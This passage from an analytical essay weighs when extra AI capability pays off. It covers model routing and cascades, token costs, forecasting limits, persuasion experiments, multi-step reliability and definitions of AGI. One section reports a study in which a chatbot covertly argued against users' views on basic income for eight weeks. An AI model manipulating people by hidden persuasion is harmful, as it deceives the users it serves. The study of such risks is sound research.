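The figure for GPT-OSS-120B matches a plain average of its scores on the four sets, so 12,000 questions from MMLU Pro seem to count as much as 500,000 chats. The separate results are more informative:

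| Questions | GPT-OSS-120B | Best small model for each question | Best single frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT prompts | 88.9% | 97.8% | 89.5% |
| Reasoning problems | 64.9% | 88.3% | 82.9% |
| MMLU Pro | 80.4% | 92.4% | 87.4% |
| SuperGPQA | 51.5% | 77.0% | 66.5% |

The frontier models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken.

The results in the middle column, where small models beat the frontier on every set, can't be achieved in practice, because picking the best model for each question requires already knowing the right answer. Picking from 20 answers also raises the score by chance. MMLU Pro has ten options per question, so if 20 programs guessed at random, at least one would be right 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰). The small models were not guessing, and they share many mistakes, but 92.4% looks less impressive next to that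 figure.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues acknowledge this selection effect and note that they chose from only three frontier models. The imbalance may be larger than that suggests. On the three sets with known answers, their figures for choosing among frontier models are identical to the scores of the best single frontier model, so choosing among them apparently brought no benefit.

Chats have no answer key, so a language model compared each reply with one from Qwen3-235B, a larger model, and counted a win or a tie as a success. GPT-5 scored 81.9%, well below GPT-OSS-120B. Most chats may be too easy to separate the two, or the judge's ratings may have depended on style and failed to distinguish good answers from better ones. The 88.9% means that the judge rated the small model's replies at least as good as Qwen's, which doesn't show that they were correct.

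In the fairest comparison, between single models on questions with known answers, GPT-OSS-120B trailed the best frontier model by 7 to 18 points. Small models also did much worse in some fields than in others. Even together, they could solve only about 41% of the reasoning problems in architecture and engineering.

All these figures are for single questions with single answers, not long tasks in which an agent uses tools and takes many steps. In an appendix, the researchers tested models on 165 tasks for a general assistant and 80 to be done through a computer's command line. The best model they ran on a Mac, MiniMax-M2.5, completed 14.2% of the first set and 37.5% of the second. It did only about two points better on data-centre hardware, so the Mac was not the main obstacle. The researchers did not run a closed frontier model on these tasks, so the results don't show how far behind the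 small models were.

### Choosing a model for each request

Routing means sending each request to the cheapest model expected to handle it. Saad-Falcon and colleagues simulated a day of 80 million requests, split between four small models and Qwen3-235B. The small models could handle 80.7% of the requests. A perfect router would cut costs by 73.8% compared with sending every request to Qwen3-235B, and a router that chose correctly 80% of the time would cut them by 59.0%.

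The second saving is 80% of the first because the simulation sends every misrouted request to the large model. A routing mistake therefore wastes money but never produces a wrong answer. Real routers also send some hard requests to models that get them wrong.

Routers can be bad at spotting hard requests. LiteLLM's *Auto Routing Benchmark*, a test by a company that makes routing software, compared two routers that each cut costs by about 58%. One used fixed rules to score how complicated a request looked, and the other used the request's meaning. On 90 questions with exact answers, the models chosen by the rule-based router got 71 right, and those chosen by the other got 82. The rule-based router did not do significantly better than assigning requests to models at random for the same total cost.

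Trained routers can do well on a narrower range of requests. *Switchcraft* (2026) describes a router for agents that call software tools, where one wrong value can make an order ten times too large. The router got 82.9% of requests right, versus 82.3% for the best single model, and cut costs by 84%. Its accuracy would have been 89.4% if it had always chosen the cheapest model that would succeed.

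### Trying the cheap model first

A system can give each request to a cheap model, check the result and pass only the failures to an expensive one, which avoids having to predict which model a request needs. The cheap model could be Amazon's Ergo, for example, which anyone can download. Amazon (2026) reports that Ergo passed 65.4% of tasks on a coding test drawn from Amazon's own businesses, while Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85.3%. The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports that Ergo costs a tenth as much as Opus.

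Let the price of one attempt by Opus be 1. Every task then costs 0.1 for Ergo's attempt, and the 35% that Ergo fails cost another 1 each. If checking is free and perfect, the average cost is

0.1 + 0.35 × 1 = 0.45

This is less than half the price of using Opus for everything, and the combination passes at least as many tasks. In general, if the cheap model costs a fraction a of the expensive one's price and succeeds with probability s, trying it first saves money whenever s is greater than a. If each check costs a further fraction c, s must be greater than a + c. Here, trying the cheap model first saves money as long as each check costs less than 0.55 of the expensive model's price.

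Checks also miss errors. Suppose Opus can do every task Ergo can. Out of 100 tasks, Ergo passes 65, Opus could pass another 20, and neither can do the last 15. If the check catches 80% of Ergo's 35 failures, 28 tasks go on to Opus, which passes 16 of them. The other seven failures go unnoticed. The combination gets 81 tasks right at an average cost per task of 0.38 times the price of an Opus attempt, whereas Opus alone gets 85 right at the full price. The combination saves 0.62 of that price per task but makes four more errors per hundred tasks, so it is worthwhile only if an error costs less than 15.5 times the price of an Opus attempt (0.62/0.04).

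| Share of Ergo's failures caught | Average cost | Tasks right out of 100 | Cost of an error above which Opus alone is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.45 | 85 | None |
| 80% | 0.38 | 81 | 15.5 |
| 50% | 0.28 | 75 | 7.3 |
| 0% | 0.10 | 65 | 4.5 |

Amazon says Ergo costs an average of $1.41 per task. If Opus costs ten times as much, the thresholds in the last column are about $219, $102 and $63. A bug that takes an engineer a day to find would cost more than any of these.

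The price ratio also varies with the task. Bien, in *Amazon Ergo 1.0 for Agents*, ran both models once on a podcast transcript to produce titles, links and a summary. Ergo cost between $0.21 and $0.35, and Opus cost $1.04. If Ergo cost a third as much as Opus instead of a tenth, trying it first on Amazon's coding tasks would cost 0.68 of Opus's price, even with perfect checking.

On Amazon's test of very long tasks, Ergo passed only 20.5% and Opus 60.1%. If Ergo's price were still a tenth of Opus's, trying Ergo first would cost about 90% as much as using Opus alone, and the saving would hardly justify the delay. But on DeepSWE, a public coding benchmark, Ergo scored 74.2% in Amazon's tests and Opus 71.3%, so a buyer with tasks like those would have little reason to pay for Opus.

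Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, give a general formula for the error rate of a cheap model followed by an expensive one:

e = (1 − d)e₁ + de₂ + Cov(D, E₂) − Cov(D, E₁)

Here e₁ and e₂ are the two models' error rates, and d is the share of tasks that go on to the second model. D is 1 if a task goes on to the second model, E₁ is 1 if the first model fails the task, and E₂ is 1 if the second model would fail it. Otherwise, each is 0. The covariances measure how much more often these events coincide than they would by chance.

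In the 80% example, passing 28 randomly chosen tasks to Opus would give an error rate of 0.72 × 0.35 + 0.28 × 0.15, or 29.4%. The check lowers this by 18.2 points because it picks out tasks that Ergo failed. But those tasks are also harder than average for Opus, which adds back 7.8 points and gives the 19% in the table.

Zellinger and Thomson tested three such pairs on 250 difficult maths questions, with Qwen3-235B as the second model. If waiting cost nothing, using Qwen alone was generally better once an error cost more than $0.10. That threshold is a fairly small multiple of the price of a question, as in the Ergo example, since even the most advanced models they considered cost about one to ten cents per question.

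In one pair that did much better, trying Llama 3.1 405B first remained worthwhile for errors costing up to $10,000. It answered fewer questions correctly than a smaller Llama model, but was better at judging whether its own answers were right. A cheap model that is better at detecting its own errors can therefore be more useful than one that makes fewer of them. Llama 3.1 405B also graded the answers in the experiment, which may have made its self-checks look more accurate than they were, though it was given the correct answers to grade against.

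Zellinger and Thomson conclude that companies automating meaningful human work should usually buy the most powerful model, because errors will cost far more than tokens. They estimate that a wrong medical diagnosis costs about $333 in malpractice payments alone. Their experiment covers only mathematics, where a cheap model's mistakes can be hard to spot. Much software comes with automatic tests that make checking nearly free, though they miss some errors.

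### Small models inside agents

An agent may call a language model hundreds of times during a job, to choose a tool, fill in a form or summarise a page. Usually, all these calls go to one large general model. In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), Belcak and colleagues propose using small models for most of the calls, because most are simple compared with what the large model can do.

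*Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, takes a similar position. It argues that agents spend much of their time coordinating steps and waiting for other software, which a more capable model does not speed up. It suggests reserving large models for the hardest cases, such as long chains of reasoning, decisions that affect safety, and combining information from very long documents.

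Newer tests suggest that some of the small models' failures come from the software around them. *EffGen* (2026) describes a framework for running agents on small models. The framework improved success rates by an average of 13.2% for models with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), but by only 6.0% for models with 32 billion. The smallest models apparently gained the most from software that allowed for their limits.

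In *Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost*, Nambiar (2026) adapted the instructions to each model on a banking benchmark. In one version, a larger model took over in difficult situations. The method requires a way to tell successful runs from failed ones. It also takes developers' time, which the 7% figure leaves out and which is worthwhile only when spread over many similar requests.

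A tight budget can reverse the usual ranking. *TimeMachine-bench* (2026) tested models on migrating whole software projects. With a budget of ten cents per task, two open Qwen models succeeded about 90% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4 less than 20%. Sonnet's tokens cost more, so ten cents bought too few to finish most tasks. The result favours the Qwen models on cost, but it doesn't show that they were better at migration.

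### When the most capable setup came last

A stronger and widely discussed claim is that a more capable model can do a simple job worse. Rui Yang Teo describes the evidence in the World Economic Forum's *Why the most advanced AI models are not always the best choice* (2026). Teo and a co-author at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built agents to resolve errors in supplier invoices for a large company, and ran four combinations of models on the same 44 test invoices.

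The most expensive combination resolved 91% of the invoices without human help. A budget one resolved 95%, and a mid-priced one resolved all of them. Every failure came in the same task, deciding whether two invoices were duplicates by weighing five competing rules. Teo thinks the top model reasoned too much and hedged on borderline matches that the others flagged.

The percentages correspond to four, two and zero failures. If the top and mid-priced combinations were equally good, all four failures would come from the same combination about one time in eight. The perfect score also doesn't guarantee reliability, because a system that fails one invoice in 15 on average would still get 44 in a row right about 5% of the time. Teo acknowledges that the sample is too small for a final ranking.

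The system handed an invoice to a person when it could not resolve it, so some of the failures scored against the top model may have been referrals caused by its hedging. An unnecessary referral takes a few minutes of someone's time, whereas paying a duplicate invoice could cost thousands of dollars. Because all four failures were of one kind, a clearer instruction about borderline matches might have removed them.

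The test gives better evidence about how the parts of a system affect each other. When Teo's team kept the top reasoning model but used a cheaper model to read the documents, computation per invoice rose by about 68% because the reasoning model had to clean up badly extracted text. The team also added a supervisor that could send work back for another attempt, which made the system slower and increased computation without resolving any more invoices. However, the test invoices had clearly defined errors, and Teo expects that another attempt may help with more ambiguous ones.

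### The case for the smartest model

In *Just pick the smarter model*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke (2026) argues that people should nearly always use the smartest model they can afford instead of searching for the smallest adequate one. Buyers pay for tokens but want a solution. If a model's tokens cost five times as much but it needs only a tenth as many, it solves the problem at half the price.

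Goedecke also argues that people don't know in advance how hard their problem is. A report that some users can't sign up may turn out to involve an overloaded database, code that works only by accident and failed sign-ups that nobody has noticed. A model just capable enough to fix the reported bug would miss the rest. Goedecke makes an exception for processing data in bulk and for large mechanical rewrites.

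The first argument is partly right. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (2026) compared the listed and actual costs of eight reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, on 12 kinds of task. The model with the lower listed price was cheaper to use in 68% of the comparisons, but in the other 32% it cost more, in the worst case 28 times as much. The comparisons were based on price, not intelligence, so even the 32% doesn't show that the smarter model was cheaper.

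The reversals happen mainly because models differ in how much hidden reasoning they write before answering. In *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), this reasoning made up 94.7% of the cost of generated text in the median case. It is worth paying for when it improves the answer, but is largely wasted on looking up a fact or formatting a list. *OckBench* (2025) found that some smaller models become expensive because their reasoning is long and unproductive.

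Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models four times each on 500 coding tasks. Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5. Kimi-K2 used the most tokens and had the lowest success rate, which fits Goedecke's argument, but Sonnet also used far more than GPT-5, and both are frontier models. The ranking by token use was much the same on the 230 tasks that every model solved, so it reflects how each model works more than how hard the tasks are.

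The models also used more tokens on the 100 tasks that none of them could solve. GPT-5 used less than half a million extra tokens on these, and Kimi-K2 used about two million. Models rarely detect when they can't solve a task, so trying a cheap model first can cost the most when it fails.

Ergo is a counterexample to Goedecke's first argument. In Bien's test it produced 23% more output tokens than Opus, but its tokens were so much cheaper that the job cost a third to a fifth as much. On Amazon's coding test, Ergo costs a tenth as much as Opus per attempt, and about 0.15 per solved task compared with about 1.17 for Opus. Ergo is therefore still cheaper when cost is measured per solution instead of per token, provided someone can tell which of its solutions work. Bien preferred Opus's output and thought it was worth the extra money, but still planned to use Ergo for the next episodes.

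The measurements give Goedecke's second argument more support. Experts had estimated how long each of the 500 coding tasks would take a person, but these estimates predicted token use only weakly. About 7% of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. The models also forecast their own token use poorly. Their forecasts had correlations of at most 0.39 with actual use and were always too low on average. Token use is only a rough guide to difficulty, but LiteLLM's finding that apparent complexity did not predict when a cheap model would be good enough supports the same conclusion.

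Someone with many similar requests can test a cheap model on a random sample of past ones and check the answers, without predicting how hard each request is. If the model gets 300 in a row right, its failure rate is probably below 1%, because a model that failed 1% of the time would do that only about 5% of the time. A programmer with one strange bug has no such sample to test on. In *Small Models Have Arrived*, French-Owen (2026) divides work roughly this way, spending tens of cents to search thousands of emails with a cheap model but almost always choosing the most capable models for writing code.

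## When does extra capability stop paying?

Buying the smartest model makes sense only if its extra capability produces a better result. Every task has a ceiling, the best result that any agent could get, however intelligent. A careful child already reaches the ceiling at noughts and crosses. The ceiling is low when nobody can foresee the outcome, as in predicting the toss of a fair coin. An agent far below the ceiling may also gain nothing from more capability if it lacks something else it needs, such as a laboratory, an audience or time.

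### Games that people have solved

A noughts and crosses player who follows a few rules never loses, so even a far more intelligent opponent can do no better than draw. Draughts is much harder, with about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions, but in 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues announced that they had solved it and that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. The American champion Marion Tinsley had come close to perfect play unaided, losing fewer than ten games in over four decades. In 1994, he and Schaeffer's program Chinook drew all six of their games before illness made him withdraw.

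Even in a solved game, extra capability can help against a weak opponent. Several moves may lead to a draw if the opponent replies perfectly, and a stronger player can pick the one this opponent is likely to answer badly. Avoiding losses therefore takes less capability than winning as often as possible.

Draws between experts don't prove that they are near the limit of possible skill, because equal players tend to draw at any level. Chess grandmasters often drew, yet computers went on to play far better than any of them. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, accepts this for chess but argues that people are already near the limit in forecasting and persuasion. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, suggests that this argument may prove wrong, as similar claims about chess did.

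### How far ahead anyone can see

In a chaotic system, small errors in what a forecaster knows about the present grow exponentially. If the starting error is e₀ and errors double every T days, the error after t days is

e(t) = e₀ × 2^(t/T)

A forecast stays useful until the error reaches some tolerable size E, which happens after

t = T × log₂(E/e₀)

Halving the starting error therefore extends the forecast by only one doubling time, and making it a thousand times smaller extends the forecast by about ten.

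In 2019 Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated that cutting the starting error in weather forecasts to a tenth would extend forecasts of day-to-day weather outside the tropics by up to five days. In the formula, this corresponds to a doubling time of about a day and a half. They put the absolute limit at about two weeks. The formula alone sets no such limit, which arises because errors in small features, such as a single thunderstorm, double faster than errors in large ones, as the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969. If one halving of the starting error adds a day and each further halving adds half as much time as the last, the total gain never exceeds two days.

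A forecaster can still be well short of the best accuracy possible, as earlier hurricane forecasts were. AFP reports in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that Google DeepMind's hurricane model makes three-day forecasts that are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026), Michael Lowry reports that, up to 6 September of the 2026 season, the model predicted storms' paths better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, by up to 30% at five days, and predicted their strength about as well. An extra day may be especially useful to, for example, a town that needs three days to evacuate.

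### Forecasting elections and interest rates

Meteorologists can estimate the limit on their accuracy by running a weather model many times with slightly different starting conditions, but nobody can rerun an election. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams using simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events. They reasoned that chance causes much of the error in such forecasts and that good human forecasters add little more.

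A common way to score forecasts, the Brier score, shows why this is hard to test. It squares the difference between the forecast probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If an event has probability p and the forecaster says q, the average score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Even the best possible forecaster will have some error, because the available information doesn't settle what will happen. For events with a 70% chance, a forecaster who correctly says 70% has an average Brier score (squared error) of 0.21. Always saying 60% gives 0.22, and always saying 50% gives 0.25. It would take more than 300 such questions to tell the forecaster who says 70% from the one who says 60%.

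Better information raises the limit on forecasting accuracy. If a private poll shows which half of these events have a 90% chance and which half have a 50% chance, the best possible average score improves from 0.21 to 0.17. An agent that finds more evidence may therefore beat a forecaster who had reached the old limit.

The forecasting platform Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals won by only 0.26 points per question in summer 2026, a lead far too small to rule out chance. They had won by 1.25 in the spring and by 20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives a 95% confidence interval of about 11 to 29 points for the 2025 lead, so it was very unlikely to be luck. Even in summer 2026, four of the ten professionals each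 beat every bot.

The bots have scored close to the professionals for two seasons. Both teams could be near the highest achievable score, but two seasons are too few to tell whether the bots have leveled off or are overtaking the professionals.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test that compares AI with superforecasters, people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, which the institute published in July 2026, reported that several AI systems were statistically level with the superforecasters. On questions taken from prediction platforms, where people forecast events and sometimes bet on them, a system from the company Cassi ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast. Many AI systems also ranked above the superforecasters on questions about regularly published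 data, such as share prices, though these results were preliminary.

However, the superforecasters' predictions dated from 2024, and the institute had to extrapolate from them. *Not So Fast*, a reply from Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, objects that these forecasters worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts, although teams do better than individuals. Good Judgment also suspects that the AI systems copy market prices. In an earlier test, forecasts from the model GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown.

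In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) compared ForecastBench's forecasters with those prices. Of 527 forecasters, 442 scored worse than the price they had been given, and none reliably beat it once Dominus allowed for the number of comparisons. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to doing so.

The market price may therefore be about as accurate as a forecaster with only public information can get, though Good Judgment reports that its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on US interest-rate decisions. Before the September 2025 decision, they gave a 100% chance of a cut, while the market price implied a chance in the low 90s. The cut happened, but one correct forecast is weak evidence, and moving from 92% to 100% improved the Brier score on that question by less than 0.01.

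In live tournaments, bots have done at least as well as most skilled people. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reports that on 20 August bots held five of the top ten places in the summer Metaculus Cup, including first. A year earlier, de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. Alexander (2026) goes further in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writing that AI equals or beats top humans on traditional questions. It is not yet known whether it also does so on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a market crash.

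Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is in doubt but not refuted. AI has caught up with the human forecasters it has been compared with, but nobody has shown that it clearly beats a well-run team on geopolitical questions. A small lead could be valuable to someone who trades on thousands of forecasts but almost worthless to someone making a single decision.

### Changing people's minds

Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested a slightly different kind of persuasion in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Members of the public rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics,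 had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win cash prizes.

The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat did. AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. None of the 275 laypeople and debaters matched the AI average. In a later experiment, each person could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence over an unrelated chat, while the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

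Much of AI's advantage came from how much it wrote. The models replied in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to roughly human message length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The debaters may have been close to the most anyone can achieve with 50 words every minute and a half, but a 14-minute conversation clearly allows more than they achieved.

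The experiments don't directly refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because they measured agreement with a policy and willingness to give up a few pence, which is only a mild test of whether people will act against their own interests. They do undermine the reason for the prediction, since skilled people turned out to be well short of the limit of persuasion. The choice of model also matters. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven leading models and found that they outperformed standard campaign advertisements, with Claude models the most persuasive.

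When Hackenburg and colleagues asked people again five to ten months later, however, AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

A persuasive agent also needs someone to talk to. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday use. For some of them, the chatbot quietly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while one openly persuasive conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much.

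This is partly because opportunities were rare. After five weeks, only a third of the people in the hidden-persuasion group had seen any mention of basic income. Velez and colleagues added an economic news story and suggested topics to prompt more mentions, but 40% of the group still never saw one. If the hidden arguments had no effect on those people, the average effect on everyone else was 0.034/0.6, or about 0.06 standard deviations. That is still a sixth of the effect of the open conversation, so a passing remark also persuades less than a sustained argument.

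Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the large effects seen in studies have not appeared in real politics. The number of people reached helps explain why. If 1% of voters have a persuasive conversation, an agent that moves them by 13 points instead of 8 shifts average opinion by an extra 0.05 points. For a charity whose donors have already agreed to chat, the same improvement could be worth a lot.

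### A hundred easy steps

People may think that a task has no use for more capability because every step in it is easy. But small failure rates add up, as with the coffee robot, and on longer tasks even a 1% failure rate per step matters a lot. The table assumes that the steps are independent:

| Reliability per step | Chance of completing 100 steps | Steps it can do with a 50% chance of success |
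|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 |

The first two agents would score almost the same on a test of single steps, but the second completes the whole task more than twice as often. Cutting the error rate tenfold lets an agent manage tasks about ten times as long, which helps explain how METR's time horizon can grow quickly while scores on short tasks barely change.

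Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave language models a table of words and numbers, then asked them to keep a running total as words arrived. Each step needed only a lookup and an addition, so the models didn't have to plan or know anything. Larger models kept the total correct for much longer, even when smaller ones made almost no mistakes at the start. Models also became more likely to make mistakes once their earlier mistakes were in their context, so the steps were not independent. Models that reason before answering largely avoided this problem.

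Checking each step can make an agent much more reliable on long tasks. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and a check catches 95% of its errors and lets it try again. Only about one step in 2,000 then ends in an undetected error, and the chance of completing 100 steps correctly rises from 37% to 95%. Taking a majority vote among three independent attempts at each step instead would raise that chance to 97%.

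In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Elliot Meyerson and colleagues used voting to get a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, to make all 1,048,575 moves correctly in a 20-disc Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves discs between three pegs without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The researchers gave the model the strategy and requested one move at a time, repeating each request until one answer was three votes ahead.

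This worked because someone had already divided the task into small steps, each request contained everything the model needed, and most of its errors were random. Voting fails when the model makes the same mistake on every attempt, for example by misreading an ambiguous instruction. Checking a step afterwards also doesn't help if nobody can undo it. A robot that opens the wrong cupboard can close it again, but it can't undo dropping a glass. More capability per step helps most on long tasks where errors are hard to detect or impossible to reverse.

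### Ability among the most able people

In *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?* (2021), Matt Brown, Jonathan Wai and Christopher Chabris looked for a level above which more intelligence stops helping people. They used data on 48,558 people from four long-running American and British studies, and found no point above which higher scores stopped being associated with better results in education, work and other parts of life. Justin Arneson, Paul Sackett and Adam Beatty reached a similar conclusion in 2011 about performance at college and in the US army.

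The pattern seems to continue even among exceptional people. Harrison Kell, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow followed 320 Americans who had scored in the top 0.01% for mathematical or verbal reasoning before age 13. By age 38, 44% had doctorates, compared with about 2% of the general population. In related research, people nearer the top of the most able 1% earned more doctorates and patents than those nearer the bottom. Some of this may come from the opportunities a high score brings, such as a place at a better university.

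*The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compared the pay of about 59,000 Swedish men with their scores on a compulsory military test. Average scores rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at roughly one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them.

Ability can still raise pay even when the highest earners don't have the highest scores. Suppose 1,000 able men earn €60,000 each and 1,000 more able men earn €80,000, but luck makes ten men in each group very rich. Half of the very rich then come from the less able group, so their average score is lower than that of the men on €80,000. The more able group still earns about €20,000 more on average. The Swedish result shows that the highest pay is a poor sign of the highest ability, perhaps because luck and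 family background matter more at the top.

It may not hold elsewhere either. Bernt Bratsberg, Ole Rogeberg and Marko Terviö repeated the comparison in *Steeper at the Top* (2024) and found that scores kept rising with earnings among the best paid in Norway and Finland.

Leadership may be an exception. In 2017 John Antonakis, Robert House and Dean Keith Simonton compared the IQ scores of 379 managers with leadership ratings from people who worked with them. The ratings peaked at an IQ of around 120 and then declined. They measured how colleagues saw the managers rather than how well their teams performed, so very intelligent managers may only have been harder to follow. That would still be a limitation in a job that consists largely of being understood.

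These studies all compare people with other people, so they can't show how much an agent far beyond the human range would gain. They do suggest that ordinary jobs don't stop rewarding ability just above the average.

### When intelligence is not what is scarce

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, borrows an idea from economics to describe limits of this kind. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and hiring more pilots does little good once it has run out of planes. Amodei proposes measuring the "marginal returns to intelligence" in the same way, by asking how much being smarter would help with a given task, and how soon.

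Amodei lists five things that can limit what intelligence achieves. Experiments take time, for example because cells need time to grow. Data may be lacking, as in particle physics, which has many theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Some systems are too chaotic to predict. The other two limits are the laws and habits that restrict what people allow, and the laws of physics.

To see the effect of the first limit, suppose a research project is 60% thinking and 40% waiting for experiments. If AI makes the thinking ten times faster, the project takes 0.06 + 0.4 = 0.46 of the original time, so it goes about 2.2 times as fast. Even instant thinking would make it only 2.5 times as fast. But a more capable researcher might also design better experiments and so need fewer of them. If that halves the waiting, the project with tenfold faster thinking goes about 3.8 times as fast.

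Amodei expects intelligence to get round many limits in this way over time, and thinks that more talented researchers could make major discoveries in biology at least ten times as often. One reason is that discoveries often come late. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. The delay suggests that they lacked insight rather than equipment.

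Amodei still expects diminishing returns. *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence* quotes a later interview in which he doubts that a "Machine God" would be much more effective than 100 million geniuses. A commenter in an online discussion of *Machines of Loving Grace* objects that Amodei gives no reason for AI progress to stop near the level of the best humans. Both could be right, since AI could keep improving while each improvement adds less to a project that depends on slow experiments.

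Codreanu and colleagues conclude in *AI in Science* (2026) that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking. They surveyed 637 scientists in the US and Britain for Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech. The scientists estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. The survey measured scientists' impressions rather than their output, but Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, also identifies validation as the new bottleneck.

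A growing backlog of untested hypotheses makes the ability to generate more of them less valuable and the ability to choose among them more valuable. Suppose a laboratory can test ten hypotheses a month and one in 20 turns out to be right. It makes six discoveries a year, and an agent that supplies a thousand more hypotheses of the same quality would not increase that number. But an agent that can pick out hypotheses with a one in ten chance of being right would double it without any extra experiments.

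## Does AI need a target level such as human-level intelligence?

A developer could work out what each task requires without setting an overall level for AI to reach. Most leading AI companies do set one. They say they are building artificial general intelligence (AGI), and most definitions of AGI compare AI with people. In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders also proposed limits on how far AI may go beyond people. A level that is a poor goal could still be a good limit, because a goal should depend on what makes AI useful, while a limit should depend on what makes it dangerous.

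### Three definitions of general AI

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed several levels instead of a single cut-off. An AI is "competent" at a task if it does at least as well as the median adult who has the relevant skill. It is "expert" if it reaches the 90th percentile of those adults, "virtuoso" if it reaches the 99th, and "superhuman" if it outperforms all humans. They rate narrow and general systems separately, so a chess program can be both narrow and superhuman. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues defined AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult.

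| Definition | Level required | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Better than people | Most economically valuable work |
| Morris and colleagues' "Competent AGI" | Median skilled adult or better | A wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Well-educated adult or better | Ten areas of mental ability, such as reasoning, memory and vision |

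An AI could satisfy the second and third definitions without being able to pick up a cup. OpenAI's definition covers physical work, but the word "most" allows an AI to skip much of it. How much depends on whether one counts work by wages, hours or number of tasks. The set of valuable tasks also changes as machines take them over. For example, people were once paid to do arithmetic that calculators now do, but nobody would count a pocket calculator as progress towards AGI.

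Hendrycks and colleagues went furthest in turning their definition into a test. They gave each of the ten areas a tenth of the total, and scored GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%. Both models are now old, but GPT-5's result still shows that a total can hide a missing ability, because the model scored zero for storing new long-term memories. Running a household requires that ability, though translation may not. An AI with full marks in the other nine areas would score 90% and still be unable to run a household.

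### The case for specialists

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) reject all three definitions in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. One of the four researchers is Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI. The group argues that human intelligence isn't general, so matching it wouldn't make an AI generally intelligent.

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that humans seem general only because people judge generality by what humans do. Evolution made humans good at what survival required, such as walking, handling objects and planning. These skills feel easy to people but are hard for machines, while the reverse is true of chess. AI researchers call this pattern Moravec's paradox. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but an ordinary computer can beat him. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that he is good at chess only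 compared with other humans, who are bad at it.

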